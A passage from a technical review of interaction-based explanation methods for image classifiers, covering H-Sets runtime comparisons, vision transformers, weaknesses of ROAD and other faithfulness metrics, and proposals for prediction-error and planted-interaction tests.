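| ImageNet, DenseNet121 | 0.25 | 13.82 | 0.08 | 3.62 | 18.00 | 17.15 |
| ImageNet, MobileNetV3 | 0.09 | 7.57 | 0.13 | 15.97 | 9.96 | 46.46 |
| CUB, VGG16 | 0.17 | 9.92 | 0.03 | 2.09 | 15.66 | 25.00 |
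| CUB, ResNet101 | 0.08 | 7.69 | 0.06 | 1.29 | 16.35 | 18.48 |
| CUB, DenseNet121 | 0.27 | 13.32 | 0.17 | 3.78 | 15.66 | 30.97 |
| CUB, MobileNetV3 | 0.10 | 5.92 | 0.06 | 3.55 | 18.21 | 17.39 |

H-Sets took about 70 to 500 times as long as IG. At 20 seconds per photograph, H-Sets takes five and a half hours to explain 1,000 photographs, while IG takes about three minutes. CASO took 13 to 120 times as long as CAFO and got the same ROAD scores.

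In the MoXI column, the times for VGG16 and DenseNet121 on CUB are identical, including their standard deviations, and so are the times for ResNet101 on the two datasets. At least one of these matches is probably a copying error.

The computation a masking method needs depends mainly on the number of regions and the order of the interactions. For Archipelago's detector and a complete MoXI run, it grows with the square of the number of regions. Random sampling can also become less accurate as the order rises. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the variance of a common sampling method's estimates. With n features and m model calls, the bound for an interaction of order k grows like n^(k−1)/m when k is at least two. With 196 patches, going from pairs to trios could therefore require up to 196 times as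 many calls for the same accuracy.

Hessian methods are slow mainly because each row of the matrix needs extra backward passes. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the overhead of H-Sets to computing second derivatives and scoring sets. But in their timings for VGG16 on CUB, about 13 of the 25 seconds don't depend on the number of sets. IG, which chooses the seeds, takes only 0.17 seconds, so most of the fixed time probably goes to the segmentation model.

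Network size is a poor predictor of running time. MobileNetV3 is the smallest of the four networks, yet both CASO and H-Sets ran slowest on it for ImageNet.

### Vision transformers

Mehrotra and colleagues did not test vision transformers. They say adapting H-Sets to these models is non-trivial because transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, and they leave it to future work.

Computing the derivatives should be possible, since most vision transformers already use smooth units. But the first layer of a standard vision transformer combines all the pixels of a patch in a weighted sum, and pixels in different patches can interact only through these sums. The strongest Hessian entries might therefore follow the patch grid instead of the outlines of objects. If so, looking for interactions between patches would be simpler.

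Masking methods have an advantage here because a transformer can leave patches out of its calculation. Leaving patches out also removes the need for ROAD's interpolation when testing a map.

### Do these tests measure interactions?

ROAD uses a map only to rank single pixels. The models f (both features needed), g (additive) and h (redundant) all have the IG scores (2, 2), so their maps give the same ranking. A method that also reported which of these models had an interaction would not score higher on ROAD for doing so.

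A removal test can even give a map a worse score for highlighting an important group. Suppose a classifier adds 3 points if at least one of patches a and b is visible, and 2 points if patch c is visible, so the full image scores 5. One map ranks c first because c has the largest Shapley value, 2 compared with 1½ each for a and b. Another map ranks a and b first because together they supply 3 of the 5 points.

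| Removal order | Output after each step | ROAD-style score |
|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 3, 3, 0 | (2 + 2 + 5)/4 = 2.25 |
| a, b, c | 5, 2, 0 | (0 + 3 + 5)/4 = 2 |

The second map scores lower because removing a has no effect while b is still visible. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, point out this problem with redundant features and prefer to remove the least important features first. That order also favours the first map here.

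Sparse maps create another problem because most of their pixels have tied scores. Five sets of 2,000 colour values from H-Sets cover at most 10,000 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet photograph, so at least 80% of the pixels score zero. Once removal reaches these pixels, their order depends on how the software breaks ties, so the rest of the curve does not measure how faithful the map is.

ROAD's interpolation probably favours compact regions as well. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar (Rong and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.89 on CIFAR-10), so the interpolation can restore scattered pixels almost exactly, but not the detail inside a large patch. H-Sets groups grown from random seeds averaged 0.27 on ImageNet, above IG's 0.18, which fits this explanation. But compactness can't be the only factor, because IG beat those random-seed groups on CUB.

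Faithfulness correlation has a different limitation, because it assumes that the effect of masking a group is roughly the sum of its members' scores. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) write it as the correlation, over all subsets, between the total score of the masked features and the change in output. For the scores (2, 2), masking neither feature, one, the other or both gives totals of 0, 2, 2 and 4. The output falls by 0, 2, 2 and 4 in g, by 0, 4, 4 and 4 in f, and by 0, 0, 0 and 4 in h. The correlation is 1 for g and 0.82 for both f and h, so the interaction lowers the correlation, but you can't tell from the correlation which kind of interaction is present.

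With more features, sometimes no map can rank the effects correctly. For example, if the model is x₁·x₂ + x₃·x₄ and all four features are 1, masking features 1 and 2 or features 3 and 4 lowers the output by 1, while masking 1 and 3 or 2 and 4 lowers it by 2. A correct map would have to give {1, 3} and {2, 4} higher totals than {1, 2} and {3, 4}. No map can do this, because the totals for {1, 3} and {2, 4} add up to the sum of all four scores, and so do the totals for {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

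Guo and colleagues prove that if one map's totals correlate best with the effects for every collection of subsets, that map is optimal on ten faithfulness metrics at once. Their proof shows that such a map would have to rank all the effects correctly. The example shows that a classifier with interactions may have no such map.

### Faithfulness tests disagree with each other

A 2025 review, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, reports that the common tests ROAR, ROAD, deletion and insertion usually rank methods differently. Deletion removes the top pixels, and insertion adds them to an empty image. The review also describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong map that beat leading methods on existing metrics.

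The choice of replacement can determine whether a test works. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, 2026) compared saliency methods on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed the top-ranked patches and measured the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

| Ranking | Patches turned black | Patches left out of the calculation |
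|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black patches, the best methods barely beat a random ranking and HiResCAM did slightly worse. All three were clearly better than random when the transformer left the patches out. This is strong evidence against filling removed patches with black, at least for this network. The study covered only one classifier, which was right 57% of the time, so its ranking of the methods may not apply elsewhere.

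*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) found the same weakness in a test that checks whether deleting the relevant pixels lowers the output. The test couldn't distinguish real maps from random ones. Even if metrics agreed, that wouldn't show that a map is useful. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared three faithfulness metrics, including insertion and deletion, with a measure of how much the maps helped in practice, and found that all three predicted this poorly.

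### Predicting masked outputs

A better test would ask an explanation to predict the classifier's output for masked images that the method hasn't used. An explanation with scores for features and pairs makes a definite prediction for any coalition S:

predicted v(S) = e₀ + Σ eᵢ + Σ eᵢⱼ,

where the sums run over the features and pairs inside S. With the IG scores (2, 2) and no pair score, the prediction for f is 2 when one feature is visible, but the real output is 0. The average squared error over the four coalitions is 2. Setting both feature scores to 0 and the pair score to 4 reduces the error to 0. The IG scores are already exact for g, so this test can tell f and g apart.

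*Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) uses a weighted version of this error. Each patch or word stays visible with probability p, so a high p puts more weight on nearly complete inputs. With p = 0.7, a typical test image keeps about 137 of its 196 patches, which is much closer to a normal photograph than the eight patches in MoXI's main result.

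FIxLIP explains networks that score how well a caption matches an image. In the paper's tests on two datasets, pair-based explanations did better than maps of single features. FIxLIP sets its scores to minimize prediction error, so some of its success on that measure is by design. The paper also extends the insertion and deletion tests to pairs, which provides a more independent check.

A formula has to be tested on masks that were not used to fit it. An input with 196 patches and 30 words has 25,425 pairs, so a formula with a score for each pair could fit thousands of masked inputs and still predict new ones badly. SmoothHess's prediction test applied the same idea to tiny changes in pixel values.

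H-Sets scores aren't measured in logits, so they can't predict outputs directly. Researchers could still fit one conversion factor on some images and test the predictions on others, using the 32 coalitions of H-Sets' five sets.

### Planting known interactions

Researchers can also build a task in which they know which features interact. *XAI-TRIS* did this for images in 2023, testing 16 explanation methods on three network designs. Schwenke and Atzmueller used logical rules such as AND, OR and exclusive or, and included irrelevant inputs as a reference. No single-feature method they analysed captured all the necessary information in every case, but scores for pairs helped distinguish the rules.

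A network may not learn the rule that researchers planted. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, therefore tests explanations on tabular data twice, first on the true function and then on trained models. On the true functions, Oh's method recovered the interactions with no false positives. On trained models, 86% to 91% of its top-ranked pairs were real, compared with 91% to 95% for dedicated interaction scores. The drop suggests that some apparent mistakes come from what the model learned rather than from the explanation.

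Tests also need cases with no interaction, where any interaction a method detects is a false positive. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which audits language models, starts from real answers and plants either nothing or effects of known size. When interactions are planted, the researchers can count how many a method finds and how many of its findings are correct.

The two-mark test suggested earlier could use three image classifiers: one that needs both marks, one that needs either, and one that adds their effects. Four masked images would show the interaction each classifier had actually learned. A good method should link the marks in the first two classifiers but not in the third. H-Sets would probably fail on the second, because it keeps only positive Hessian entries.

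### Comparing methods at the same cost

The H-Sets benchmark compares H-Sets, which takes 20 seconds, with IG, which takes a tenth of a second. In those 20 seconds, IG could produce dozens or hundreds of maps and average them. In Rong and colleagues' 2022 test on CIFAR-10, averaging IG over noisy copies of the image gave a better ROAD ranking than plain IG. The H-Sets benchmark should have included this averaged version as a baseline.

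Work on estimating Shapley values and interactions already fixes the number of masked images each method can use. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) divides each image into 16 patches, few enough to calculate the exact Shapley values from all 65,536 coalitions. It then compares the errors of different estimators using from 17 to 20,000 masked images.

The most accurate method can depend on how many model calls are allowed. Thies and colleagues report that, before their own method, ProxySPEX was the most accurate interaction estimator with few calls and KernelSHAP-IQ with many. Their method, ProxySHAP, fits decision trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs and calculates interactions from the trees. Over 54 datasets, it had the lowest error with both few and many calls. An equivalent comparison for explanation maps would plot prediction error against computing time, with IG,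 DeepLIFT and the interaction methods all given the same time on the same hardware.
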